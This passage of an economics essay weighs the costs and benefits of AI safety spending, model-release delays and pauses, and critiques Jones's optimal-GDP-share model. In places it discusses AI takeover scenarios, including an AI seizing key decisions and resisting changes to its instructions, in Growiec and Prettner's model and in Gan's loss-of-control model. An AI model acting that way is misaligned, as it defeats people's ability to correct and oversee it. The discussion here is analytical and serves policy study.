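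European officials also estimated compliance costs in euros but described the safety benefits only in words. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021), which accompanied the proposed AI Act, put the cost of meeting the requirements at about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* notes that the study behind the Commission's assessment calculated only compliance costs. Critics then used those costs to argue against the law, and one think tank applied the study's upper estimate of 17% to all AI investment to reach a total of more than €30 billion. CEPS (2021), the Brussels institute whose researchers had worked on the study, replied that the main costs fell only on high-risk systems. Nobody had produced a comparable figure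 for the law's benefits.

American officials have done no more. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that developers report on their most powerful models. It estimated the burden at about 5,000 hours of work a year, but put no value on any disaster that the reports might help to prevent. The UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* put no monetary value on the costs or benefits of any option, because the evidence was changing so fast.

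### What safety money buys

Money for AI safety pays for researchers, computing power, tests of new models and staff at regulators. None of these lowers the risk directly. Research has to produce something useful that would not have arrived in time anyway, and developers have to adopt it. Suppose that a $10 billion programme has a 10% chance of producing such a method, that there is a 30% chance every leading developer then uses it, and that using it removes 5% of a 1% risk:

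0.10 × 0.30 × 0.05 × 1% = 0.0015 percentage points

This is almost exactly the programme's break-even point on the cautious inputs. None of the assumptions is extreme, and halving the first three would put the programme's value at about $1.2 billion. Government money may also replace money that companies would have spent, which would lower the first figure.

Nobody can observe how much a programme changes the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, so the direct evidence is expert opinion. Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to imagine that governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against AI risks. The panel's estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm fell by about ten percentage points to 12% for dangerous capabilities, by nine points to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, and by eight points to 9% for misalignment.

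The panel's answers can't show that spending would remove that much of the risk from a global catastrophe. If it could, Shulman and Thornley's preferred estimate of 0.5 points would look modest. The experts had no budget or list of measures to consider, and the researchers acknowledge that different people may have pictured different policies. The experts' estimates of all three risks fell by a little under half, which may mean that they applied a rule of thumb. Also, a measure that prevents a $100 billion cyberattack may do nothing against a system that outwits its developers. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed this kind of difference for biosecurity.

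Forecasts on more specific questions are better evidence. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters estimated the yearly risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models matched top virologists at solving laboratory problems. With safeguards on those models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, the estimate fell to 0.4%.

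These measures, which a government can describe and cost, would cut the risk by 1.1 percentage points a year. If an epidemic killed 100,000 people, 4% of them American, that cut would be worth about $440 million a year at $10 million a life, before counting larger epidemics or economic damage. The figures are still forecasts, but the experts who made them knew what they were forecasting and work on similar problems. No comparable estimate exists for research on misalignment. Hubinger has said that Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, which suggests both that the problem is important and that money has not solved it so far. Jones's economic models have to assume a figure for how effective spending is.

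### When safety research speeds AI up

Safety research can also raise the risk. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. Paul Christiano and other researchers developed it partly to make AI systems do what people want. It helped turn language models into popular products such as ChatGPT, and the money that followed sped up the whole field. Defenders of the technique can reply that companies would have found another way to make chatbots useful, perhaps a worse one, but this can't be tested.

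The Institute's forecasts suggest that even a small acceleration in AI progress could outweigh a safety programme's benefit. The median expert's estimate of the risk by 2050 is four percentage points higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. A programme that made rapid progress 0.1 percentage points more likely, and slow progress less likely by the same amount, would therefore add 0.004 points to the risk. That is more than twice the 0.00155-point reduction a $10 billion programme needs to break even, assuming the catastrophes are equally deadly. The comparison is rough, because the experts were not estimating the effect of deliberately changing the speed of progress. But it shows that an analyst should subtract any risk added by acceleration from a programme's risk reduction before using the break-even table.

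Some kinds of safety work are more likely than others to accelerate AI development. Making a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful and easier to sell. Protecting its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) from theft does not make it more capable, and neither does screening DNA orders. A government unsure about acceleration can start with those two measures.

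### Diminishing returns

The first researchers on a problem usually take the most promising ideas, so each further billion dollars tends to reduce the risk by less. Suppose the first $1 billion of AI safety spending lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.004 percentage points, and each later billion achieves half as much as the one before. On the cautious inputs, a billion dollars must lower the probability by about 0.00015 points to be worth spending. The fifth billion meets this threshold, with a reduction of 0.00025 points, but the sixth achieves only 0.000125. The best budget is therefore $5 billion, and its benefits are worth $50 billion.

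If each of those billions were ten times as effective, the total benefit would be about ten times as large, but the best budget would rise only to about $9 billion. When returns fall this fast, a government can be badly wrong about effectiveness and still choose a reasonable budget. The estimate matters more when returns fall more slowly. If each billion achieved 90% as much as the one before, the best budget would be about $31 billion at the original effectiveness and $53 billion at ten times that. There is little evidence on which pattern fits AI safety. The field has been small until recently, which suggests that good ideas remain, but a shortage of experienced researchers could make a sudden increase in funding wasteful. A government could learn more by raising its spending in stages and checking what each stage produced.

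## What preventing catastrophe costs, including delayed benefits

A government could try to prevent an AI catastrophe by spending $10 billion on a safety programme or by making developers wait before they release a new model. Making them wait would cost the government almost nothing, but it could cost the public far more than $10 billion if the model would have raised incomes or helped to cure diseases.

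### Four kinds of cost

Public money pays for research grants, testing laboratories and inspectors. It is the easiest cost to measure because it appears in a budget.

Companies pay compliance costs for staff time, outside audits and better security, and pass some of these costs on to customers. The European Commission's estimate for the AI Act covered compliance costs of this kind.

Slower progress costs people whatever the delayed systems would have given them, including higher incomes and, for some, more years of life.

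Taxes cause a further loss because they discourage work and investment. In Circular A-94, OMB puts this loss at 25 cents for each dollar raised and asks for a supplementary analysis that multiplies public spending by 1.25. The $10 billion programme then costs $12.5 billion, and on Shulman and Thornley's cautious inputs it has to lower the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 52,000, rather than 1 in 65,000, to justify its cost. Their $400 billion package would cost $500 billion and still pass the cost-benefit test.

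Published estimates of justified spending mostly count public money. Shulman and Thornley's figures are budgets, and Jones asks what share of GDP to invest in safety. But his main precedent, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, is the US response to Covid-19. He observes that the country "spent" about 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, to address a 0.3% risk of death. Losing output this way is more like slowing AI down than funding research.

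Many proposed rules would also work by slowing AI down. A pause on large training runs, a limit on computing power or a waiting period before release would need few officials and little paperwork, so an analyst who counted only government spending and compliance costs would approve almost any of them.

### A 90-day delay

An analyst who values an American killed by AI at $7 million must use the same value for an American who dies because a treatment arrived too late. Counting only the deaths that a rule prevents would be as one-sided as EPA's turbine study.

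An example calculation needs a figure for the income that a delay would postpone. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call growth of 4% to 5% a year a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years and growth above 10% extremely unlikely. American growth is normally about 2%, so one year at 4.5% would make a $30 trillion economy about $750 billion a year larger than normal growth would.

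Suppose that a 90-day delay postpones a gain of that size, along with medical advances that would save 100,000 American lives a year, or about 3% of all deaths:

Lost income: $750 billion × 90/365 = $185 billion

Lost lives: 100,000 × 90/365 × $7 million = $173 billion

The total is $358 billion. On the cautious inputs, a fall of 0.1 percentage points in the probability of catastrophe is worth $646 billion, so the delay pays for itself if it lowers the probability by

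($358 billion ÷ $646 billion) × 0.1 points = 0.055 points

This is about 1 in 1,800, which is 36 times the fall in risk needed to justify the $10 billion programme. It is about a twentieth of Ord's 1% estimate of the risk for the decade, but more than three times the sceptics' estimate of the entire risk, 0.016%, so the sceptics should reject the delay even if it made AI perfectly safe.

The next table varies the assumptions. *One Quadrillion Dollars* (Wolfers and Vanek Smith, 2026) considers a permanent 50% rise in American productivity. The last row uses the income gain from that scenario and adds the assumption that AI prevents half of all American deaths.

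| Yearly income gain | Lives saved per year | Cost of a 90-day delay | Fall in probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75 billion | 10,000 | $36 billion | 1 in 18,000 |
| $750 billion | 100,000 | $358 billion | 1 in 1,800 |
| $15 trillion | 1.5 million | $6.3 trillion | 1 in 100 |

A higher VSL strengthens the case for delay only up to a point, because it also raises the value of the lives that the delayed medicines would have saved. In the middle row, the delay would have to lower the probability of catastrophe by at least 0.027 points, however highly the analyst valued a life. Age also matters, because new medicines would mostly save older people. If the typical patient gained ten years, HHS's value per year of life would make each death prevented worth about a third of the ordinary VSL.

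The example assumes that the economy catches up once the delay ends. If AI instead raises the growth rate permanently, the economy stays 90 days behind and loses at least $185 billion every year. At a 7% discount rate, those losses have a present value of $2.6 trillion, and the delay would need to lower the probability of catastrophe by about 0.4 percentage points to offset them.

On the other hand, a rule that delays new models still lets people use the old ones, which companies are still learning how to use. Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of a journal article, argues that tasks only people can do will hold back growth until AI can do nearly all of them. If so, a short delay to the newest models postpones little income in the near term, and the top row is closer to the truth. Jones has been a paid employee of Anthropic since 30 June 2026, but he finished the article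 before the company approached him.

The blog post *financial costs of an ai pause* (2026) assumes that restrictions on the most powerful data centres would slow AI progress fivefold, and would also affect some harmless research because regulators could not always identify it. A five-year pause of this kind would put AI four years behind. At the middle row's rate of $1.45 trillion a year, that delay would cost $5.8 trillion before discounting. To justify the cost, the pause would have to lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.9 percentage points.

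### Investors' losses

In September 2026 a reader of Slow Boring, Matthew Yglesias's politics newsletter, asked whether a slowdown in AI would burst the bubble and sink the economy. Share prices soon gave a hint of who would lose from a slowdown. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the chipmaker Nvidia fell more than 3% on 14 September while Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose, as investors began to favour companies that could profit by spending less on AI.

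The analysis should not count falling share prices as a separate cost. If Nvidia earns less because Meta buys fewer chips, part of Nvidia's loss is Meta's gain. Much of the rest reflects the income that AI would have created, which the delay example already counts. The engineers would eventually find other work, and the electricity would go to other uses. A crash that caused a recession would add a real cost, because people would be out of work until they found new jobs.

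In *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?* (2026), the economist Justin Wolfers says he thinks Americans should be more comfortable with losing their bet on AI. He writes that the investment amounts to only a year or two of GDP growth, while the possible gains and losses from very powerful AI run to quadrillions or quintillions of dollars, far more than the trillions that investors might lose.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the country must continue because it has already spent so much. The money spent on data centres is gone whether or not progress slows. But Wolfers, like Posner, compares a cost with everything at stake, although a slowdown would remove only part of the danger. If a slowdown destroyed $2 trillion of real value, it would have to lower the probability of catastrophe by about 0.3 percentage points to justify that loss, using the cautious inputs, and not every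 slowdown would do that. The quadrillions of dollars at stake also include the benefits of AI, which a slowdown would delay.

### Faster growth against a chance of extinction

Jones (2024) asked in *The AI Dilemma* when society should use an AI that makes people much richer but might kill everyone. In the simpler model of the working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), society chooses how many years to run such an AI. Each year raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. Jones stresses that he made up these risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

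He values a year of life at about $250,000, or six times the average American's consumption. If the yearly risk is 1%, running the AI for another year therefore costs 6% of a year's consumption in expected loss of life (1% × 6). The gain is 10%, so society should start running it. If the yearly risk were 2%, the cost would be 12% and society should never start.

The dollar value of a year of life rises as people get richer. Society should stop using AI when that value reaches ten times annual consumption, because the expected loss from extinction then equals the gain from growth. With logarithmic utility, society stops after 40 years, having increased consumption 55-fold and accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. With the utility function ū − 1/c, under which the value of an extra dollar falls faster, it stops after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57% and a total extinction risk of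 4%.

In Jones's richer model, society chooses once whether to use the AI or never use it. Consumption grows by 2% a year without the AI and 10% a year with it, but using it carries a one-time risk that everyone dies at the start. The table gives the largest risk worth accepting. The parameter γ, called η in the Ramsey formula, measures how fast extra consumption loses value. It is one for logarithmic utility and two for ū − 1/c.

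| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The middle row is easy to check. If consumption today is 1, Jones's value of life makes ū equal to 7, so utility is 7 − 1/c. With his discounting, total well-being is 325 without the AI and 341.7 with 10% growth. Society should accept a risk δ as long as

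(1 − δ) × 341.7 > 325

which gives a limit of 4.9%. Infinite consumption raises the total only to 350, because utility has a ceiling.

This ceiling does not apply to longer lives. If AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, life expectancy in the model doubles from 100 years to 200, total well-being rises to 458, and the acceptable risk rises to 29%. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". Cancer and AI can both kill a person, so an analyst who counts only one of these risks will get the wrong answer.

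The 29% depends entirely on the assumed medical progress, and Jones has no evidence that AI would halve the death rate. It also assumes that there is no safer way to get the same cures. A specialised system for designing drugs might provide many of them with much less danger. Jones notes that it may be best to wait until the risk can fall no further before making the choice.

Houlden (2024) added a six-month pause to the model, in a case where AI brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk. If the pause lowers the yearly risk to 0.95% or 0.9%, the effect ranges from a loss of about 0.4% of the future's value to a gain of 3.27%. The pause helps only if the value of extra consumption falls slowly, and even then only with a low discount rate or the larger cut in risk. This is probably because a society where that value falls sharply would run the AI only briefly, so it gains little from making each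 year slightly safer.

### Bostrom's case for people alive today

The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since about 170,000 people die every day without it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that successful superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

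(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Governments usually discount future benefits, which lowers the highest acceptable risk below 97%. With constant death rates and a 3% discount rate, 1,400 years of expected life are worth about 33 years today and 40 years are worth about 18, so the limit falls to 44%. At a 7% discount rate, it falls to 26%. These limits are still high, but they come from comparing launching now with never launching.

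Bostrom mainly asks how long to wait while researchers make the system safer. During each year of waiting, about one in 40 people die who would otherwise have had a chance at a very long life. Suppose that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. At a 50% risk, waiting a year lowers the risk by five percentage points. The deaths during that year offset only about 1.25 points of that gain, because half of those people would have died in the launch anyway. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the risk falls to about 20%, after almost nine years. If the risk starts at 10%, launching immediately is better.

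In Bostrom's fuller models, the best delay before launching advanced AI usually gets longer if people discount the future or value their thousandth year of life less than their fiftieth. It gets shorter if the quality of life after the launch is higher. Old and sick people should want an earlier launch than young and healthy people, who can wait longer.

He often finds it best to develop the technology quickly and then pause before using it widely, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers can learn most once they have the actual system to study, so he assumes that safety improves very fast for weeks or months and then fairly fast for about a year. The best pause often lasts months or a few years. This result depends on that burst of progress, which nobody has observed. The policy also requires developers to stop when competitive pressure is strongest.

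Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. AI development could move to the military or to less careful countries. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could leap forward dangerously when it ended. An analyst can subtract these risks from the benefit of a delay before comparing that benefit with the cost.

In *full speed ahead*, the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as a case for speeding up AI and calls that position "abhorrent". The paper favours early launches in many scenarios, but Bostrom introduced the forum version, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with a warning that other important factors would affect which timeline is best overall. The largest omission is future generations, who would lose everything in an extinction but little from a delay of a few years. A government that counts only living citizens also leaves out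 future generations, so it can't dismiss Bostrom's argument for that omission alone.

### Whose computing power to use

A government can also make AI safer by changing how developers use their computers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that devotes 50% of its computing power to making its AI more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to get from an AI that automates coding to one that outperforms top experts.

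If the computing power for safety research comes out of customers' share, new capabilities arrive on schedule but customers get less service in the meantime. If it comes out of the share for capability research, safety researchers have longer to prepare for each advance, but customers wait longer for better models and for the computing power that becomes free when the capability research is finished. Gan compares the two options by how much each lowers the risk for a given loss of service.

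The best source of computing power depends on how much of the company's total will be available to customers afterwards. In the baseline, taking it from customers costs less if they will later receive more than 63.5% of the total. They would receive 95% if all the freed computers could serve them, but would stay at 45% if computers built for training could not be used for anything else. In the second case, capability research should contribute too, as it should if it uses more than about 64% of the computing power to begin with. Gan notes that in one leading company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of computing costs were for uses other than serving paying customers, so the baseline may not describe a real company well.

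Gan then allows customers to lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. Most of the extra safety work comes early, because knowledge gained at the start protects against every later danger. The probability of catastrophe falls from 25% to 14%, or from 75% to 51% in a more pessimistic version. Also cutting capability research lowers these probabilities by less than one additional percentage point.

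Gan describes these figures as a conditional scenario, not an estimate of the real risk. The modelled catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control, so the VSL may not apply to all of it. Still, the cost looks small beside the modelled benefit. At the $1.45 trillion a year used in the delay example, two months of lost service would cost about $250 billion. If the catastrophe were as deadly as the one in Shulman and Thornley's calculation, the extra safety research would have to lower its probability by 0.04 percentage points to cover that cost. The reduction in Gan's model is 11 points.

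## Economic models of the optimal share of national income

Shulman and Thornley estimate the cost of a list of measures and ask whether the benefits cover it. Economists can also calculate what share of its income a society should spend on AI safety to leave people best off. Charles Jones of Stanford did this in 2025 and concluded that the United States could justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year, even counting only the benefits to people alive today. That is about $310 billion a year, compared with at most $10 billion over a decade for Shulman and Thornley's AI programme.

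### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones compares the risk from AI to the Covid-19 pandemic, which killed 1.3 million Americans. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large, so Jones suggests that a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile.

Jones accepts that the analogy is loose. The pandemic was short, and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount to give up. In an earlier paper with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he estimated that Americans would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid the deaths entirely, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%.

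The pandemic supports less spending than it first seems to. If a 0.3% risk justifies losing 4% of one year's GDP, a 1% risk justifies losing about 13% of one year's GDP, or 1.3% a year over a decade. The price per life was also low, at $1.1 million per death prevented if losing 4% of GDP (about $3,400 a person) lowered each person's risk of death by 0.3 percentage points. Americans' behaviour is therefore consistent with a VSL of $10 million, but also with one of $2 million. However, the 0.3% measures deaths that happened despite the precautions, and nobody knows how many deaths the precautions prevented.

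In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (2025), Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raised a different doubt. Lashkari pointed out that Covid was plainly killing people and the costs of fighting it were well defined, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what spending to reduce it would achieve.

### Jones's decision problem

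Jones also argues from the VSL, under which avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or somewhat more than 5% of GDP per person. But $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, and real spending would remove only part of it, so Jones built a model to account for this.

In the model, people live through a period of *T* years, and at the end of it AI may kill everyone. They choose how much to spend on safety, *x*, to maximise

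u(c) + [1 − δ(x)] × β × V, where c + x = y

Here *y* is income and *c* is what people have left to consume. Their well-being from that consumption is u(c), which has the same curvature as ū − 1/c. The probability of extinction, δ(x), falls as spending rises. *V* is the well-being people can expect from the rest of their lives if they survive, and β discounts it to the present.

Spending is at its best level when

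u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the well-being people lose by giving up one more dollar of consumption, and the right side is the well-being they gain because spending that dollar makes them slightly more likely to survive. If the left side is larger even for the first dollar, they should spend nothing on reducing the risk.

Jones rearranges this condition into a form that is easier to use:

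s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × value of life

In Jones's model, the optimal share of income to spend on safety, *s*, is approximately η multiplied by the risk and the value of life, where η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1% and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. With an η of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a life worth 180 years of consumption, Jones gets a share of 1.8%. This rule is nearly the same as Parson's correction to Posner, in which the right budget equals the expected loss multiplied by the responsiveness of the risk to spending.

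An η of 0.01 means that doubling the safety budget would remove about 0.7% of the risk. The optimal share of national income to spend on safety is proportional to η, but Jones offers no data for this seemingly modest value, and Lashkari's slides put two question marks by it.

For the full solution, Jones needs a formula that gives the risk at every level of spending:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

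His baseline inputs are:

- a risk without any spending, δ₀, of 1%;
- a share of that risk that money could ever remove, φ, of one half;
- an effectiveness, ξ, of one half, which means that spending one full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk and so lower the total from 1% to 0.75% (this determines α);
- a period, *T*, of ten years;
- a VSL of $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption;
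- no value for future generations.

A 40-year-old with 40 years left will have only 30 left when the danger arrives, so Jones reduces the 180 years to 135. Discounting at 1% a year for ten years brings that down to about 122.

### The draft's results

In the baseline case of Jones's March 2025 draft, the optimal policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk of AI catastrophe from 1% to 0.67%. The optimal share falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is only 0.5%, to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, and to 10.2% if the danger is 20 years away.

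These results are much higher than the 1.8% from the simple formula, mainly because η is 0.275 in the baseline solution instead of 0.01. A 1% increase in spending therefore lowers the risk 27 times as much as in Jones's cautious calculation.

Jones then ran the model ten million times with inputs drawn at random. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0% to 100%, the VSL from $5 million to $15 million and the period from five to 20 years. The share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate ranged from 0% to 99%. The best share to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP across the runs. The best share was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When Jones raised the maximum risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the best share was zero in 13% of the runs.

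Zero appears because even the first dollar removes only a limited amount of risk. In Jones's approximation, people should spend nothing when

ξ × T × willingness to pay < 1

Willingness to pay is the amount people would give, in years of income, to eliminate all the removable risk. At the baseline it is 0.5% of 122 years, or about 0.6, so the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3 and spending is worthwhile. If the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the left side would be 0.3, too low to justify spending. Ineffective research also lowers the left side, so the runs in which optimal spending is zero combine a small risk with a poor ability to reduce it.

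The published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, states the same main conclusion in its abstract, but the period of danger is now "the next decade or two". Jones has since maintained this conclusion. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, quotes him saying that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

### Ten years of spending against one year's cost

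A hand calculation gives a very different answer at the baseline. Spending a full year's GDP removes half of a 0.5% risk, or 0.25 percentage points. A life is worth 122 years of consumption, so the gain is

0.0025 × 122 = 0.3 years' income

The cost is one year's income, so the country gets back about 30 cents for each dollar. Early dollars do slightly better than later ones, because each removes a fraction of the risk that is left. The first dollar returns

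0.693 × 0.005 × 122 = 42 cents

where 0.693 is −ln(1 − ξ), the rate at which the first spending eliminates the removable risk. A programme that loses money from its first dollar should not get 15.8% of GDP for a decade.

The difference comes from how the draft handles *T*. Its equation for the best level of spending is

e^(αx) = α × φδ₀ × βV ÷ u′(c)

Jones sets α at ten times 0.693, or 6.93, because spending lasts ten years. The right side is then 4.2 when spending is zero, as if the first dollar returned $4.20. But the model measures the value of life in years of consumption and subtracts the lost consumption only once. A person who gives up 1% of income every year for ten years loses ten times as much as someone who does so for one year. The draft therefore appears to compare ten years of risk reduction with one year of lost consumption.

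Changing the units does not remove the problem. If the unit is a decade's income, a life is worth 12.2 units instead of 122, and the first dollar still returns 42 cents. Jones calls the spending a "one-time investment" in slides from August 2025. But if people pay only once, they should get only one year's worth of risk reduction, and the first dollar still returns 42 cents.

The draft's numbers also arise this way, since solving its equation with the inputs above gives exactly 15.8%, 8.3% and 5.9%. The August slides use the same equations and report the same simulations. Jones clearly means the periods to match, because in his introduction he spreads the $100,000 over ten to 20 years before comparing it with annual income.

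The next table makes people bear the cost in all ten years.

| Case | Best share of GDP in the draft | Return on the first dollar, periods matched | Best share of GDP, periods matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | $0.42 | 0 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | $0.21 | 0 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | $0.85 | 0 |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | $0.17 | 0 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | $0.98 | 0 |
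| VSL of $15 million | 20.2% | $0.63 | 0 |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | $1.27 to $1.55 | 3% to 5% |

The draft says the last case triples the value at stake, but its figure of 29.5% fits a slightly larger increase, so the table gives a range. That case is the only one of the 12 Jones reports that still justifies any spending. In the simulations, spending nothing would be best in roughly 85% of the runs instead of 33%. With risks of up to 10%, it would be best in about half of the runs.

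A smaller problem is that the model treats income and consumption as equal, although GDP per person is about $85,000 and consumption per person only about $56,000. A year's GDP therefore costs about 50% more than the model assumes, which lowers the return on the first dollar to 28 cents. The figures below keep Jones's simplification, so they slightly favour spending.

### Assumptions that restore the headline

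Spending 1% of GDP a year is still optimal if the risk is high enough. Matching the periods has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so the draft's result for a 0.5% risk now applies to a 5% risk.

| Risk over the decade | Best share of GDP, periods matched |
|---|---|
| Below 2.4% | 0 |
| 2.6% | 1% |
| 5% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 15.8% |

Jones chose a 1% risk of extinction to be cautious, and his slides cite a survey of AI researchers with a median of 5%. His main result would still hold by a wide margin if he used 5% in the model, but those researchers were not forecasting the next ten years. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert also gave 5%, but by 2050 and only if AI progress is rapid. If a 5% risk of extinction arrives after 20 years instead of ten, the optimal share is about 1.5% of GDP a year.

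The claim is harder to defend if the risk is 1%. Even if money could remove the whole risk instead of half of it, the first dollar would return only 85 cents. Alternatively, a year's GDP would have to eliminate 87% of the removable risk, instead of 50%, to justify spending 1% of GDP. If both assumptions change, so that all the risk is removable and a year's GDP eliminates 80% of it, the best share to spend is 3.7% of GDP.

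Raising the VSL to about $26 million would also restore the claim. At HHS's central value of $14.1 million, the first dollar spent returns only 60 cents. Counting one future generation also restores the claim, but Jones presented his result as not needing future generations.

### The first billion and the first trillion

A best share of zero in this model is weak evidence about the value of the $10 billion AI programme, because Jones's formula for effectiveness makes returns diminish very slowly. In a $30 trillion economy, a dollar spent after the first trillion still removes 98% as much risk as the first dollar. Returns to real research probably diminish much faster, and a trillion dollars is far more than the field could use.

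Jones's formula also implies that small budgets reduce risk very little. Shulman and Thornley expect their $400 billion package to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. At Jones's baseline, $400 billion lowers the risk of extinction by only 0.0046 points, and the first $10 billion lowers it by about 1 in 870,000. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious inputs, the $10 billion programme must lower the risk by 1 in 65,000 to pass a cost-benefit test. It therefore fails at Jones's baseline, but would pass if early research were 20 times as effective as his formula implies.

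His simpler rule has the opposite bias. If η is always 0.01, the first dollars are extremely effective, so spending nothing is never best. With the periods matched, the rule gives 0.18% of GDP, or about $54 billion a year, while the other formula gives zero at the same 1% risk. There is no evidence on which formula is closer to the truth.

In his August slides, Jones calls spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion a year, "straightforward to justify". At his baseline effectiveness, justifying that sum requires a risk of about 2.4% over the decade. It may also be more than safety research could use. Jones asks what effective measures would look like and suggests a slowdown or a focus on narrower AI for uses such as medical research.

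Lashkari doubts that a government can choose safety spending separately from the pace of AI, since most proposals for reducing the risk also affect development. By Lashkari's figures, total AI investment was about 1% of US GDP in 2025. A safety budget that large would probably consist mostly of output lost by slowing AI development. The analysis would then have to subtract the cost of the delay, which Jones's model omits.

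Lashkari also asks whether people should average over probabilities that nobody knows. A society that dislikes this uncertainty might instead choose the policy that does best under the worst plausible estimate. Suppose one group puts the risk over the decade at 10% and another puts it at 0.016%. With the periods matched, the average of about 5% justifies spending 8.3% of GDP a year, and the worst estimate justifies 15.8%. But the effectiveness of safety spending is just as uncertain as the risk. The rule supports large budgets only if the analyst is pessimistic about the risk and confident that spending reduces it. If it is plausible that spending achieves nothing, the worst case for any budget is that people pay for it and die anyway, so the cautious choice is to spend nothing.

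### Growiec and Prettner's scenarios

Jones assumes that the danger comes once and then passes. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, allow for an AI that seems safe at first and kills everyone decades later. They study "transformative AI", which can do every economically valuable task better than people, and they divide the future into four steps:

1. Transformative AI arrives, with probability *p₁*.
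2. It takes over the main decisions from people, with probability *p₂*.
3. Its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start, with probability *p₃*, and humanity dies out.
4. Its goals are good at first, but it cannot correct them when circumstances change, with probability *p₄*, and humanity dies out later.

The total probability of doom is

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If each of the four probabilities is 50%, the total is 19%. Growiec and Prettner use the word "doom" for permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, but they treat it as extinction in their calculations.

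The fourth step covers several kinds of failure. An AI might pursue growth while pollution slowly builds up to a lethal level, and resist any change to its instructions when people notice. It might provide everything people asked for but not something essential they forgot to mention, such as breathable air. Or it might stop working after people have forgotten how to run the economy without it.

If AI never takes over, consumption grows by 1.75% a year, because slow human decisions hold the economy back. If AI takes over and its goals stay good, growth could reach 30% a year. This makes a takeover the source of both the danger and the largest gains, which is a strong assumption. If people could keep control and still get most of the growth, they would have little reason to accept the danger.

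*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticizes work of this kind for assuming that misaligned superintelligence will harm people. Anyone who accepts this objection can enter a lower risk in Jones's model. Growiec and Prettner equate misalignment with extinction, so the objection changes how to read their results. If only one misaligned takeover in ten killed everyone, and the others were harmless, a planner could accept ten times the probability of misalignment.

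### The 0.28% limit

Growiec and Prettner ask what risk a benevolent planner would accept for faster growth. The question is close to the one Jones asked in 2024 about using a dangerous AI. If extinction can happen only at the moment of takeover, the planner accepts a probability *p* as long as

(1 − p) × well-being with takeover > well-being without it

With a 3% discount rate, 30% growth and the paper's preferred curvature for well-being, the limit is 0.28%. (One sentence misprints this as 0.0028%.) The planner would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. If the AI has a 0.003% chance of killing everyone immediately, the chance that it kills everyone 50 years later must be below about 1.2% for the planner to accept. If the danger keeps growing along with consumption, the planner never accepts it.

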